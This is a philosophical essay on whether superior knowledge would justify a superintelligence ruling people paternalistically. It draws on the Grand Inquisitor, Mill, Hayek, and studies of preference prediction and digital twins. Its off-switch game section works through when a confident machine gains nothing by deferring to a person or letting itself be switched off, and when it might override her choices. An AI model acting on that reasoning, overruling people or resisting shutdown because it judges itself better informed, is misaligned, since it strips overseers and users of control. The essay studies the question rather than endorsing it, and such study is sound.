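# Would Superior Knowledge Justify Paternalistic Rule by a Superintelligence?

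## The Grand Inquisitor's argument and the ruler who really knows

Paternalism means interfering with or managing people's choices without their consent, for their own good. Few people object when parents treat small children this way, but many object when a doctor or a government does it to an adult, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether they are right to. Much of the case against paternalism concerns the people who practise it. Officials know less about other people's lives than they think. They also like being in charge, and they easily believe that whatever keeps them in charge is best for everyone.

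A ruler without those failings would be harder to argue against. There is no clear example in history, but a superintelligence, meaning an artificial mind that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, might come closer than any person has. If it knew what would make people happy and wanted that for them, would it still be wrong for it to run their lives?

The Grand Inquisitor in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* gives one of the most famous speeches in favour of paternalistic rule. He is a ninety-year-old cardinal who has heretics burned.

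### Ivan's story

In Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), the sceptic Ivan tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, the plot of a poem he has made up. In it, Christ briefly returns to sixteenth-century Seville, the day after the Inquisition burnt almost a hundred heretics. He says almost nothing, but the crowd recognises him, and he heals a blind man and raises a seven-year-old girl from her coffin. The Grand Inquisitor, an old cardinal, sees this and orders his guards to arrest Christ, and the crowd makes way for them.

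That night the Inquisitor comes alone to the cell, announces that he will burn his prisoner in the morning, and explains why. He complains that Christ gave people freedom when he could have given them happiness. In the Gospels the devil tempts Christ three times in the wilderness: to turn stones into bread, to throw himself from the temple so that angels will catch him, and to take the kingdoms of the world. Christ refuses each time. The Inquisitor thinks each refusal was a mistake, because bread would have won people's obedience, a miracle would have settled their doubts, and Caesar's sword would have ended war. The Church has since accepted what Christ turned down. In Helena Blavatsky's translation of Dostoevsky's *The Grand Inquisitor*, the Inquisitor says that the Church "corrected and improved" Christ's teaching and has long worked for the devil.

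The Inquisitor offers mankind a life in which others make the decisions. People will work, and in their free time they will have songs and games, like children. They may sin with the rulers' permission. The rulers will decide who may live with a wife or mistress and who may have children, based on how obedient each person has been, and they will resolve every trouble of conscience. Billions of people will be happy, but the hundred thousand who rule them will be unhappy because only they will know the truth.

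The prisoner listens to all this in silence, then kisses the old man on the lips. The Inquisitor shudders, opens the door and tells him never to come back.

### The argument in steps

Without the scenery, the speech comes to something like this:

1. Most people cannot bear freedom.
2. They would be happier without it.
3. A few people know this and are able to arrange it.
4. Whoever loves people will do what makes them happy.
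5. So whoever loves people should rule them, and should deceive them if the arrangement requires it.

The Inquisitor gives several grounds for the first step. He says that free people will never share, so they will never all have enough to eat. They find it agony to decide for themselves what is good and evil. They also long to worship what everybody else worships, and slaughter one another over what it should be. The second step follows from the first if someone can lift these burdens, and he thinks the Church can. The rulers will deceive people by governing in Christ's name after abandoning him, and by promising a heaven in which they do not believe. In Blavatsky's translation, they "deceive them for their own good", which is close to a definition of one kind of paternalism.

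The Inquisitor defends the fourth step least, although his argument depends on it most. He tells Christ that if Christ had respected man less, he would have asked less of him, and that this "would have been more like love". The Inquisitor therefore sees that respecting people can conflict with making them happy, and he chooses their happiness. The first three steps are claims about what people are like and who knows it. Someone could accept all three and still deny that love, or anything else, gives one person the right to rule another on that basis.

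The University of Notre Dame's *Fyodor Dostoevsky's The Grand Inquisitor*, a teaching page, gives another version of the argument. In it, most people are too weak to choose the path to salvation and will lose heaven whatever happens, so the Church may as well make them secure on earth. This version suits the Inquisitor's position in the Church better than his beliefs. He tells his prisoner that the dead will find "nothing but death" beyond the grave, so the fate of souls cannot be his own reason. His case concerns happiness in this life, and a ruler of any religion or none could make it.

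### What is wrong with the rulers

Alyosha attacks the people who would be in charge instead of answering the argument step by step. He says they feel no noble sorrow, only "simple lust of power, of filthy earthly gain, of domination", and that they want a kind of universal serfdom with themselves as masters.

Ivan concedes most of this. Even if all the others want only gain, he asks, couldn't there be one man among them who starved himself in the desert, never stopped loving humanity, and came to believe that most people would never be able to use their freedom? One such man at the head of the movement, he says, would be enough for a tragedy. So the lust for power is Alyosha's accusation, which Ivan accepts for the followers but rejects for their leader.

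The novel gives stronger evidence that the Inquisitor does not believe in God. Alyosha guesses that this is the Inquisitor's whole secret, and Ivan, who invented him, says that it is "perfectly true".

The Inquisitor's claim to knowledge looks weaker the longer he talks. He concludes from fifteen centuries of history and his own attempt at holiness that free people will never manage to feed themselves and that their science will end in cannibalism. Only one of his predictions can be tested within the story, and it concerns his own actions rather than humanity's future. He says repeatedly that he will burn his prisoner the next day, but he lets him go that same night.

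The Inquisitor also claims to love mankind, while calling people "weak, vicious, worthless, and rebellious". Dostoevsky pointed this out himself when he introduced the chapter to students in St Petersburg on 30 December 1879. According to *Dostoevsky's Prophecy of Soviet and Post-Soviet Being* (Tulchinksii, 2022), he told them that the lofty Christian view of humanity had sunk to the view one takes of a herd of animals, and that there was contempt where there was supposed to be a social love for humanity.

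The chapter doesn't give enough evidence to conclude that the Inquisitor is fooling himself, though many readers think he is. He knows he is lying to others, and he expects the lying to make him suffer. Ivan describes him as a man whose eyes were opened. The best evidence that he is deceiving himself is the ending, where he longs for his prisoner to answer him, shudders at the kiss and abandons the execution. The kiss "glows in his heart", but he "adheres to his idea". He could be refusing to admit what he has just learned, or he could feel drawn to something he still thinks is mistaken.

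Critics have filled the gap in opposite ways. The literary scholar Konstantin Mochulsky, quoted at length in First Things' *Faith and Freedom*, finds a hatred of human freedom beneath the Inquisitor's false compassion. Brown's *D.H. Lawrence, the Grand Inquisitor, and Fascism* (2021) reports that Hannah Arendt saw as much lust for power in the Inquisitor as pity, and that Lawrence, late in life, largely took the Inquisitor's side. Dostoevsky's own views can't settle the matter because, as the *Partisan Review* essay *The Grand Inquisitor* (1954) points out, he stands at two removes from the Inquisitor, with Ivan in between. The charge of self-deception may be correct, but it is an inference readers make.

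### Soft and hard paternalism

Whether Alyosha is right affects what one should even call the Inquisitor's rule. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), suggests three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing something, or by failing to do it, when

1. this interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy;
2. X does it without Y's consent; and
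3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare, or in some way promote Y's interests, values or good.

The power-hungry Jesuits Alyosha describes fail the third condition, so they are tyrants rather than paternalists. The one sincere lover of humanity whom Ivan imagines among them meets that condition.

The first condition, interference, is broad. Dworkin counts lying as a clear case of it, along with withholding information that a person has a right to have. A more recent paper, *Internal and External Paternalism*, likewise counts interference with a person's freedom of information as well as with freedom of action. A ruler could therefore be thoroughly paternalistic without using physical force. The second condition requires only that Y has not consented. Y need not have refused, and may not even know that anything is happening. The Inquisitor boasts that people brought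 him their freedom of their own accord, but whether an agreement counts when one side has lied about its terms is a question for later.

Paternalists disagree about whether to interfere with somebody who understands the risk. The usual example comes from *On Liberty* (1859) by John Stuart Mill, the best-known critic of paternalism. An official sees a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge and has no time to warn him. Mill thinks the official may grab the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man "does not desire to fall into the river". In Dworkin's retelling, the man speaks only Japanese, so nobody can explain the danger to him.

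This much is soft paternalism, which allows interference only when a person is not acting voluntarily and knowingly, or for as long as it takes to find out. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes a passage in which the philosopher Joel Feinberg puts the rule in nearly those terms for the state. Once the man on the bank understands what is wrong with the bridge and still wants to cross, even in order to die, a soft paternalist has to let him, while a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop him.

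Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism, according to whether the paternalist corrects people's means or their ends. A weak paternalist will force a seat belt on someone who prefers safety to convenience. If a motorcyclist would rather feel the wind in his hair, a strong paternalist will force a helmet on him because he thinks that preference is foolish. The Inquisitor is at the far end on both counts. He grants that nothing is "more seductive" to people than freedom of conscience, but he would take it from them anyway.

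If the man simply doesn't know that the bridge is unsafe, a ruler who knows can tell him, and there is then no need to overrule him. The hard cases are those in which he has been told and still wants to cross.

### The fully informed ruler

Ivan answered Alyosha by asking him to imagine a ruler without greed. One can go further and imagine a ruler without ignorance either. This fully informed ruler, by stipulation, knows what would make people happy, wants that for them, and can bring it about. A superintelligence is the obvious candidate for the role. Theаrgument assumes such a ruler without predicting that any AI will fit the description, and it leaves open whether anyone could tell if one did.

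It also does not make the Inquisitor right about human nature. People may be happiest when they run their own lives, even with the burdens that brings. If so, the fully informed ruler knows this and leaves them alone. The argument concerns only the cases in which the ruler knows that a person would be happier if it overruled her, and she does not want it to.

The new ruler still resembles the Inquisitor in many ways. It has no greed and makes no mistakes about happiness, but it has at least as much power as he had, and nobody has agreed to its rule. It might even lie, if people were happier not knowing the truth. So for each objection to the Inquisitor, we need to ask whether it still holds when the ruler knows what makes people happy and cares about them.

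Some objections are epistemic, meaning they rest on what the ruler does not know or gets wrong. Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, lists the "best judge" argument among the strongest standard objections to it. On this argument, the paternalist is too far removed from another person's life to judge it as well as she can. Other objections rest on autonomy, which is governing one's life by one's own judgment, or on dignity, which is a person's standing as someone whose will others must respect, whatever her abilities. Dworkin gives the Kantian version, that denying an adult the right to make her own decisions, however mistaken, treats her as a means to her own good instead of as an end in herself.

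In *Paternalism*, Arneson (1998) makes much the same distinction between two liberal arguments against paternalism. The first is that a society that allows paternalism will end up worse off over time than one that always refuses it, even if paternalism does some good along the way. The second is that paternalism violates a right of autonomy, whether or not the results are bad. The arguments also differ in strength because, as Dworkin observed in an earlier paper on Mill, an argument from results can support a presumption against interfering but never an absolute ban.

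Mill's bridge example shows how easy it is to confuse the two kinds. He adds that when there is only a danger of harm, not a certainty, the man himself must judge whether crossing is worth the risk. One possible reason is that no bystander knows how badly he needs to reach the other side. In that case, a bystander who did know, and who also knew which planks would hold, might have a case for stepping in. Another possible reason is that the risk is his to take, in which case it makes no difference how much the bystander knows about the planks.

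Autonomy can fall on either side of this line, because writers differ on whether it is a right, a part of well-being (what makes a life good for the person who lives it), or both. Dworkin notes that if a person's good includes making her own decisions, observation alone cannot settle whether a paternalist has made her better off. If autonomy is one part of well-being among others, a fully informed ruler will know how much it is worth to each person and can interfere whenever the gain in other things is larger. But if autonomy is a strict Kantian right, the ruler lacks permission to interfere even when it knows exactly how large the gain would be.

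## Objections that depend on the ruler's ignorance or bad motives

Mill wrote *On Liberty* about governments and neighbours, who usually know little about the people they interfere with. Much of his case against paternalism relies on their ignorance, but some of it doesn't, and he moves between the two kinds of argument without saying so.

### Mill's four arguments

Mill's best-known argument, the "best judge" argument, is that even a very ordinary person knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances than anybody else can, and cares more about how her life goes. If a ruler knows more about her situation than she does and cares as much, this argument gives no reason to prefer her judgment.

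He adds that when society interferes, it has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, even if true, may not fit a particular person. Suppose most people who remortgage their house to open a restaurant regret it. A ban on such loans would also stop the few who would have done well. Learning more general truths would not help, because the presumption about restaurants is already true. The ruler would need to know about each borrower and be able to treat them differently. Parliaments can't do that for millions of people, but a superintelligence might be able to.

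Mill also wants people to try different "experiments of living", because nobody yet knows all the ways a life can go well. A ruler that already knew how every experiment would turn out could publish the results. But if it could learn them only by letting people try, it can't have started managing people too early. Perhaps it could simulate the experiments instead. If the simulation were detailed enough to trust, the simulated people might be conscious, and some of them would then have lived the failed lives.

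Mill's remaining argument is that when a person has a tolerable amount of common sense, his own way of arranging his life is best because it is his own, not because it is best in itself. This argument does not concern knowledge, so a ruler cannot answer it by knowing how the alternatives would turn out. Whether Mill is right depends on what a good life consists of.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill’s Moral and Political Philosophy* identifies two reasons Mill explicitly gives against paternalism: rulers abuse their power, and even well-meaning rulers misjudge what is good for citizens. Neither reason counts against paternalism that actually benefits people. Mill's defence of free speech as a route to truth has the same gap, since it gives him no objection to a censor who suppressed every false belief and no true one. A better argument starts from his view that happiness depends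 on using one's capacity to deliberate and choose, which makes it very hard to benefit somebody by bypassing her judgment. But a superintelligence might still manage it, since it can do things that people find very hard.

Mill imagines a ruler of roughly this kind in *Considerations on Representative Government*. He takes up the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if a good monarch could be guaranteed. He points out that the monarch would have to be "all-seeing" as well as good, and then grants even that. The result, he says, would be one man of "superhuman mental activity" running the affairs of "a mentally passive people". He argues that few people bother to think when their thoughts will have no effect, and that people stop caring about their country when they have nothing to do for it. He concludes that in a civilised country a good despotism does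 more harm than a bad one, because it saps people's energy more. His example is Rome, where two generations of mild rule under Augustus left people without the spirit to rebel against Tiberius.

So Mill's objection does not rely on the ruler's ignorance, but it is still a prediction about what being ruled does to people. If passivity made them unhappy, a fully informed ruler would know and would manage them less. Mill anticipates this reply and says that a despot who allowed a free press and local self-government would avoid much of the damage, but would to that extent have stopped being a despot. The warning about Tiberius also assumes that the good ruler dies and somebody worse takes over, which need not happen with a machine. Mill could still say that passive minds are bad even in people who are perfectly content, but then he is relying on the value of choosing one's own way.

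Mill never meant his ban on paternalism to cover everyone. He excluded children and whole peoples he called barbarians. He thought an Akbar or a Charlemagne could legitimately rule such peoples if he actually improved them. A superintelligence might see all of us that way. But Mill's exception depends on whether the subjects can improve through free discussion, not on how far ahead of them the ruler is. Most adults can, and they would still be able to if a superintelligence existed.

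### Knowledge scattered among many people

*The Use of Knowledge in Society*, by the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), argues against central planning on the grounds that no planner has all the necessary knowledge of circumstances in one place. Different people hold pieces of it, which are incomplete and often contradict one another. One of Hayek's examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling cargo steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half empty. This sort of knowledge goes out of date quickly, and a planning office can't collect it as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality.

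Markets get around the difficulty with prices. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and people all over the world use less without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

Most of these obstacles come from the limits of a planning office, which can't gather the existing knowledge, store it in enough detail or act on it in time. A superintelligence connected to every ship and warehouse could perhaps do all of this without averaging anything. Hayek calls it "just conceptually possible" that a single mind with all the information could reach the solution that prices reach. He objects to economists who start by supposing such a mind, because they "assume the problem away". His objection is fair against a plan for an actual economy, but it has less force against a thought experiment that assumes the knowledge in order to find out what else might be wrong.

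People also know things they can't put into words. A factory manager may have a rough sense of how far she could raise output before the workers' morale suffered, but be unable to explain it. The knowledge still affects what she does, so an observer who watched closely enough might infer it from her behaviour.

### What a planner would have to know about each person

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman apply Hayek's argument to a newer kind of paternalism, in which governments use taxes, default options and bans to correct the biases that psychologists have found in people's choices. Their paper *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* (2021) draws on their book *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) to list seven things a planner would need to know. The last column of the table is about whether more data and intelligence would help.

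| What the planner must know | Why it is hard | Could a superintelligence find out? |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences: what people would choose with full information, unlimited calculation and no weakness of will | People contradict themselves, and there is more than one way to resolve a contradiction | Only if there is a fact to find |
| The size of each bias | Too large a correction does harm in the other direction | Yes, by observing each person for long enough |
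| How people already correct themselves | Someone who eats dessert only at weekends may be keeping to her diet | Probably, from her behaviour or by asking her |
| How people compensate | Someone who gives up sugary drinks may eat more of something else | Yes |
| Effects on self-control over time | People who rely on outside control may get worse at controlling themselves | Yes, though it may take years |
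| How biases interact | Overconfidence can make up for impatience, so curing one alone may make things worse | Yes, with enough data on each person |
| How people differ | A single policy corrects some people too much and others too little | Yes, and it could treat them separately |

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who defends such policies, had asked why we should insist on freedom of choice if we know that people's choices lead them in the wrong direction. Much of Rizzo and Whitman's reply is that we don't know this.

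For example, Sunstein suggests that car buyers may pay too little attention to fuel costs, which could justify making manufacturers sell more efficient cars. The economists Allcott and Knittel explained the savings to people in concrete terms, such as trips to Hawaii, and quizzed them to make sure they understood. The information had no significant effect on which cars they bought. They may have cared more about legroom and acceleration, or they may have forgotten or distrusted the information. The sales figures fit any of these explanations, only some of which would justify a mandate.

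Even a policy that targets a real bias can go wrong, because people differ. Rizzo and Whitman cite data from Stango and Zinman in which 29% of people gave too much weight to the present in decisions about money, while 37% gave too much weight to the future. A policy that pushed everyone to save more would push the larger group the wrong way. Rizzo and Whitman say an omniscient planner would ideally make a separate policy for every individual, which governments can't do.

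They treat this as a reason to doubt actual planners, and it is a good one, but it does not count against a planner that has the knowledge. In *Hayek’s knowledge problem, as applied to new paternalism*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, Whitman grants that well-meaning policymakers with all the relevant information about people's preferences, biases and situations could make those people better off.

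### When there is nothing to know yet

Not knowing a person's true preferences is a different sort of gap, because even a ruler that knows everything about her can't know a preference she doesn't have. Suppose a woman is patient about money on some days and impatient on others. A planner could make her consistent by making her always patient, always impatient, or something in between, but her inconsistency doesn't show which would be right. She may not have made up her mind. Rizzo and Whitman say they know of no evidence that people always have unambiguous preferences, even under ideal conditions.

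Before a person decides, the ruler might be able to predict what she will choose, as astronomers predict eclipses. But this is a prediction of what she will choose if the ruler leaves her alone. If the ruler decides for her first, she may come to like the result and prefer it. Her preference would then agree with the ruler's decision because that decision had produced it.

How much this matters depends on what is at stake. If she would be much happier in one job than the other, a ruler concerned with happiness can ignore that she hasn't decided which she prefers. But if she would be about equally happy in both, and the question is which kind of life she wants, the ruler's knowledge of happiness gives it no reason to decide for her.

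### Who knows best?

People often misjudge their own future feelings. MindBlog's *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009) quotes a paper by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues on these mistakes. People overestimate how unhappy they will be after becoming disabled or missing a promotion, and how happy they will be after winning a prize or starting a relationship, mainly, it seems, because they imagine the event inaccurately.

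Gilbert's group tried replacing imagination with someone else's experience. Women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date with a man they had not met. Some had seen his photograph and a profile he had written, and others had seen only another woman's report of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. After making her prediction, each woman saw the other information too, so everyone went into the date knowing the same things. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that predictions based on the other woman's experience had half the error of those based on the photograph and profile.

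In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that they believed somebody would use to sort them into one of three personality types. The researchers then assigned all of them the unflattering type. Students who knew only how another student had felt about being assigned that type predicted their own feelings with 63% less error than students who had read full descriptions of the types.

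The speed-dating result comes from only 25 forecasts, and little is at stake in a five-minute date. Gilbert's group also points out that a stranger's experience is a better guide than one's own imagination only when people are fairly alike and fairly bad at imagining their own reactions, and that nobody knows how often both conditions hold in everyday life.

In both experiments the person makes every forecast herself and only her information differs, so neither compares her judgment with an outsider's. This suggests giving her the stranger's report rather than overruling her. But she may not believe the report. Even after the dates, 75% of the women thought that the profile and photograph would have been the better guide. The hard version of Mill's bridge case can arise in the same way, when someone gives the man good information but he pays too little attention to it and walks on.

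People's stated preferences can also mislead a ruler. *Sex differences in mate preferences revisited* found that people's descriptions of their ideal partner before a speed-dating event did not predict whom they desired there. A ruler that relied on questionnaires would misjudge whom people desire, though one that watched the dates might not.

None of this shows that other people know better. When a patient is too ill to decide about treatment, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a close relative, to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) systematically reviews 16 studies of how well surrogates do this. Researchers asked patients what treatment they would want in imagined situations, such as a months-long coma after a stroke, and separately asked the surrogates to guess the answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers from 2,595 pairs of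 patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them, or when the two had talked about the patient's wishes. Talking about the patient's wishes may still help, though. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a later review, gives a median accuracy of 71% and includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were noticeably more accurate.

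A crude rule can predict patients' treatment choices as accurately as the relatives who act as their surrogates. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, predicted that all patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier.) The rule ignores everything about the individual patient except the prognosis. So either the surrogates' personal knowledge adds very little, or it helps but their other mistakes cancel out the benefit.

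Mill was therefore right that outsiders know less, at least when the outsiders are human. AI systems might do better. Some researchers want to train a language model on a patient's emails, posts and other records to predict what that patient would choose. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* defends the idea, partly because surrogates are often wrong and find the decision very stressful. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, objects that if the records contain evidence of the patient's wishes, people can read it themselves. If the records contain no such evidence, the model's output will reflect what similar people want but look like knowledge of this patient. This is a real danger with today's systems. But the objection holds only if people would recognise the evidence when they read it, and a more capable system might find, across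 thousands of small decisions, a pattern that no relative or doctor would notice.

Researchers have tested prediction more widely with "digital twins", language models built to answer questions as a particular person would. Toubia and colleagues built theirs in 2025 from more than 500 answers per person. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the twins' average accuracy was 71.7%, or about 87.7% of the consistency people showed when they answered the same questions twice. This implies that people's agreement with their own earlier answers was about 82%, so a perfect score was not a realistic target for the twins.

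A high score can also hide how little a twin knows about anyone in particular. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), which compares twins with their human counterparts in 19 preregistered studies, defines individual accuracy as

$$1 - \frac{\text{average error}}{\text{range of the scale}}.$$

Suppose half of a group answers 3 and the other half answers 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. If every person's twin answers 4, the average error is 0.5 on a range of 4, so the twins score 87.5% even though they all give the same answer. The researchers therefore also calculate the correlation between the twins' answers and people's answers, which reflects how well the twins capture the differences between people.

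A paternalistic ruler would need to predict both what people say or choose and how their lives go. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) comes closer to testing this, because it examines predictions of life satisfaction. The models' errors grew towards both extremes of income, health and perceived freedom, so their predictions were less reliable for people in unusual circumstances, including those who felt least free. When predicting satisfaction, the models also gave more weight to how important people thought democracy was than the survey answers justified.

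Results like these go out of date quickly, and a superintelligence would presumably do far better. But part of the difficulty is that people's preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. A better system might foresee many of those changes, but if a patient's wishes will depend on an illness she hasn't had yet, even a complete record of her past may not be enough to predict them.

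### Predicting a choice is not knowing what is good

A system could predict every choice correctly and still not know what was good for anyone. Most of the women in Gilbert's experiment thought the profile was the better guide, so they would presumably have chosen it over the stranger's report. A perfect predictor of choices would have foreseen that, but the women would have made worse forecasts with the profile than with the report.

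*Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* distinguishes substituted judgment, in which a surrogate does what the patient would have chosen, from the best-interests standard, in which the surrogate does what most promotes her well-being. The standards may well conflict if a patient would have refused a blood transfusion for religious reasons but would live for decades with one. Substituted judgment also includes the moral claim that the right thing to do is whatever the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this claim from the question of what she would have decided, and better prediction helps only with that question.

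A ruler that only predicted people's choices and carried them out might act without asking, but it would not overrule anyone. To overrule a woman for her own good, it has to know that what she would choose differs from what would be good for her. Data on her choices are not enough to show this, because the ruler also needs to know how she would fare under each option and to have a correct view of what faring well is.

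### Bad motives

A ruler could know all of this and still use it for its own benefit. Alyosha made this complaint about the Inquisitor's followers, and Mill made it about politicians. Mill reckons that for every despot who now and then reforms an abuse, ninety-nine only create them. *Little Brother Is Watching* (2009) cites policymakers' own interests and lobbying by interested parties as reasons to expect bad paternalistic policies from democratic governments too.

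A corrupt ruler may know exactly what would make people happy and do something else, so extra intelligence does not prevent corruption and may make it more dangerous. This objection fails against the fully informed ruler only because we have stipulated that it wants people to be happy. If power tends to change what rulers want, we must also stipulate that the ruler will still want this after it takes power.

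Self-serving belief is different because the ruler is sincere. Mill worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India, and the year after he left he published his view that a despot may rule a backward people for its own improvement. That doesn't prove that his job shaped his opinion, but it is a reason to examine the opinion carefully. Officials can also go wrong with nothing to gain. In a passage from *Escaping Paternalism* quoted in Cafe Hayek's *quotation of the day 3057* (2020), Rizzo and Whitman say that policymakers who don't know people's true preferences will fall back on rules of thumb and unjustified assumptions, and presumably have biases of their own. One such assumption is that other people share one's tastes. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024), an experiment in which some participants govern the choices of others, draws on earlier research into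 this "projective paternalism" and also allows the people in charge to be self-interested. A fully informed ruler would not project its tastes onto others, because it would know what they liked, but that knowledge alone would not make it less selfish.

Machines need not have the same self-serving biases as people. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), language models predicted how well research ideas would work, including some of their own. On average, they were 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, which is indistinguishable from no bias. This is mildly encouraging, but the ideas concerned eight small machine-learning tasks, and no model stood to gain power if its idea turned out well. A system asked to judge whether it should go on ruling would have its own power at stake.

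A ruler may also sincerely think it is acting out of love for people when it mainly wants to be in charge, even if it is right about many of the things that make them happy. Its own account of its motives would not be much help. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), language models predicted their own behaviour from records of their past behaviour, and their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with what they actually did. Another model, given the same records, reached 0.28. A superintelligence might understand itself much better than that, but it could also be sincere and still be wrong about its motives.

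If a ruler loved its people and knew they would be happier running their own lives, it would step down. A ruler that loved control would instead look for a reason to stay. But as long as people really were happier being ruled, the two might govern in exactly the same way.

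## When a better-informed ruler should still let people choose: a simple model

A ruler that cares about a woman but isn't sure what would be good for her has an obvious reason to ask her, but that reason seems to disappear once the ruler knows. A simple model from AI safety research shows when this happens, and how valuable deciding for herself would have to be for an informed ruler to keep letting her decide.

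### The off-switch game

A machine will usually fail to achieve its goal if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) describes a machine that has a reason to leave the switch alone. Its only goal is to do what is good for one person, but it doesn't know for certain what that is.

The game has one possible act, whose value to the person is $U$. This can be negative. The machine moves first and has three options:

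1. It can act without asking, which is worth $U$.
2. It can hold back, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the act and let the person decide, which is worth $U$ if she allows it and 0 if she switches the machine off.

The person knows $U$. If she judges correctly, she allows the act when $U$ is positive and forbids it when $U$ is negative, so letting her decide is worth whichever is larger, $U$ or 0. A machine that decides alone has to go by the average of $U$ over all the possibilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Writing $E$ for that average, the gain from deferring to her is

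$$E[\max(U, 0)] - \max(E[U], 0).$$

This gain is never negative. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as both 0 and $U$. Its average is therefore at least as large as both 0 and the average of $U$, and the larger of those is the best the machine can do by itself. The gain is positive as long as the machine thinks the act might be good or might be bad. It falls to zero once the machine knows which, because the person will then do what the machine would have done anyway.

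### An example with numbers

Suppose a machine could accept a job abroad on a woman's behalf. There is a 60% chance that the job would suit her, in which case $U$ is +10, and a 40% chance that she would be miserable, in which case $U$ is −20. If the machine doesn't know which, accepting gives an average $U$ of $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$, so if it decides alone, it does best not to accept, which gives 0. If she knows and the machine lets her decide, she takes the job only when it would suit her, which gives an average of $0.6 \times 10 = 6$.

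People make mistakes, though. If she gets the decision wrong with probability $e$, whichever kind of job it is, then letting her decide is worth

$$0.6 \times 10(1 - e) - 0.4 \times 20e = 6 - 14e.$$

The ignorant machine should still let her decide if this is more than 0, which is true when $e$, her chance of being wrong, is below 3/7, or about 43%.

Now suppose the machine knows $U$. Without any help from her, it accepts the job if the job would suit her and declines it otherwise, which is worth 6 on average. Letting her decide instead loses $14e$, or 1.4 if she is wrong 10% of the time.

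| How often she is wrong | She decides | An ignorant machine decides | An informed machine decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 0 | 6 |
| 30% | 1.8 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine that is certain of $U$ does best to defer to a person only if that person is perfectly rational. In their example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

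The model also covers a person whose mistakes are mostly about unimportant things. She allows the act with probability $1/(1 + \exp(-U/\beta))$, where a larger $\beta$ means a less rational person. With $\beta = 5$, she would wrongly refuse the good job about 12% of the time and wrongly accept the bad one about 2% of the time. The expected losses are about 1.2 and 0.4, so the more harmful mistake has the smaller expected loss because she makes it so rarely. If everyone erred like this, even a fully informed ruler would gain little by taking over the biggest decisions. But people also make serious mistakes, such as marrying the wrong person or betting their savings.

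If the machine's beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the gain from deferring is

$$\sigma^2 E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she allows the act, so $\pi'(U)$ is how strongly her decision responds to its value, and $C$ is the event that she overrules what the machine would have done. The first term is the benefit of her knowledge, and the second is the loss her corrections would cause if they were random. As the machine becomes certain, the loss remains, but $\sigma^2$ falls to zero and so does the benefit, unless she is perfectly rational.

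Designers could try to keep a machine deferential by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. This works in the model, but the machine then does less good, and the loss is larger when it has more options. Making a ruler underconfident would also be odd if its knowledge were its main qualification.

### What deciding would have to be worth

The game assumes that the job is worth the same to the woman whether the machine accepts it for her or she accepts it herself. If deciding for herself is good for her in its own right, by some amount $v$, then letting her decide is worth $6 - 14e + v$. The informed machine should let her decide if $v$ is more than $14e$, which is 1.4 at a 10% error rate.

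So a machine that defers only because it is uncertain has no reason to keep deferring once it knows. Whether it should still let people choose then depends on how large $v$ is and on what a person must be free to do to get it.

A fully informed ruler would presumably also know when she was about to make a mistake. It could then let her decide whenever she was going to choose correctly and step in the other 10% of the time. If she gets $v$ every time the ruler leaves a decision to her, this policy is worth $6 + 0.9v$. Always letting her decide is worth $4.6 + v$, which is less unless $v$ is more than 14. So even if $v$ is large enough to make always letting her decide better than always deciding for her, the ruler may do better still by leaving her only the choices it agrees with.

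But perhaps she doesn't decide anything if the ruler would have stopped her from choosing differently. In that case the selective policy gives her no $v$ and is worth 6, so always letting her decide is better whenever $v$ is more than 1.4. The threshold can therefore be 1.4 or 14, depending on what counts as deciding, even if the facts about her happiness and her mistakes are the same.

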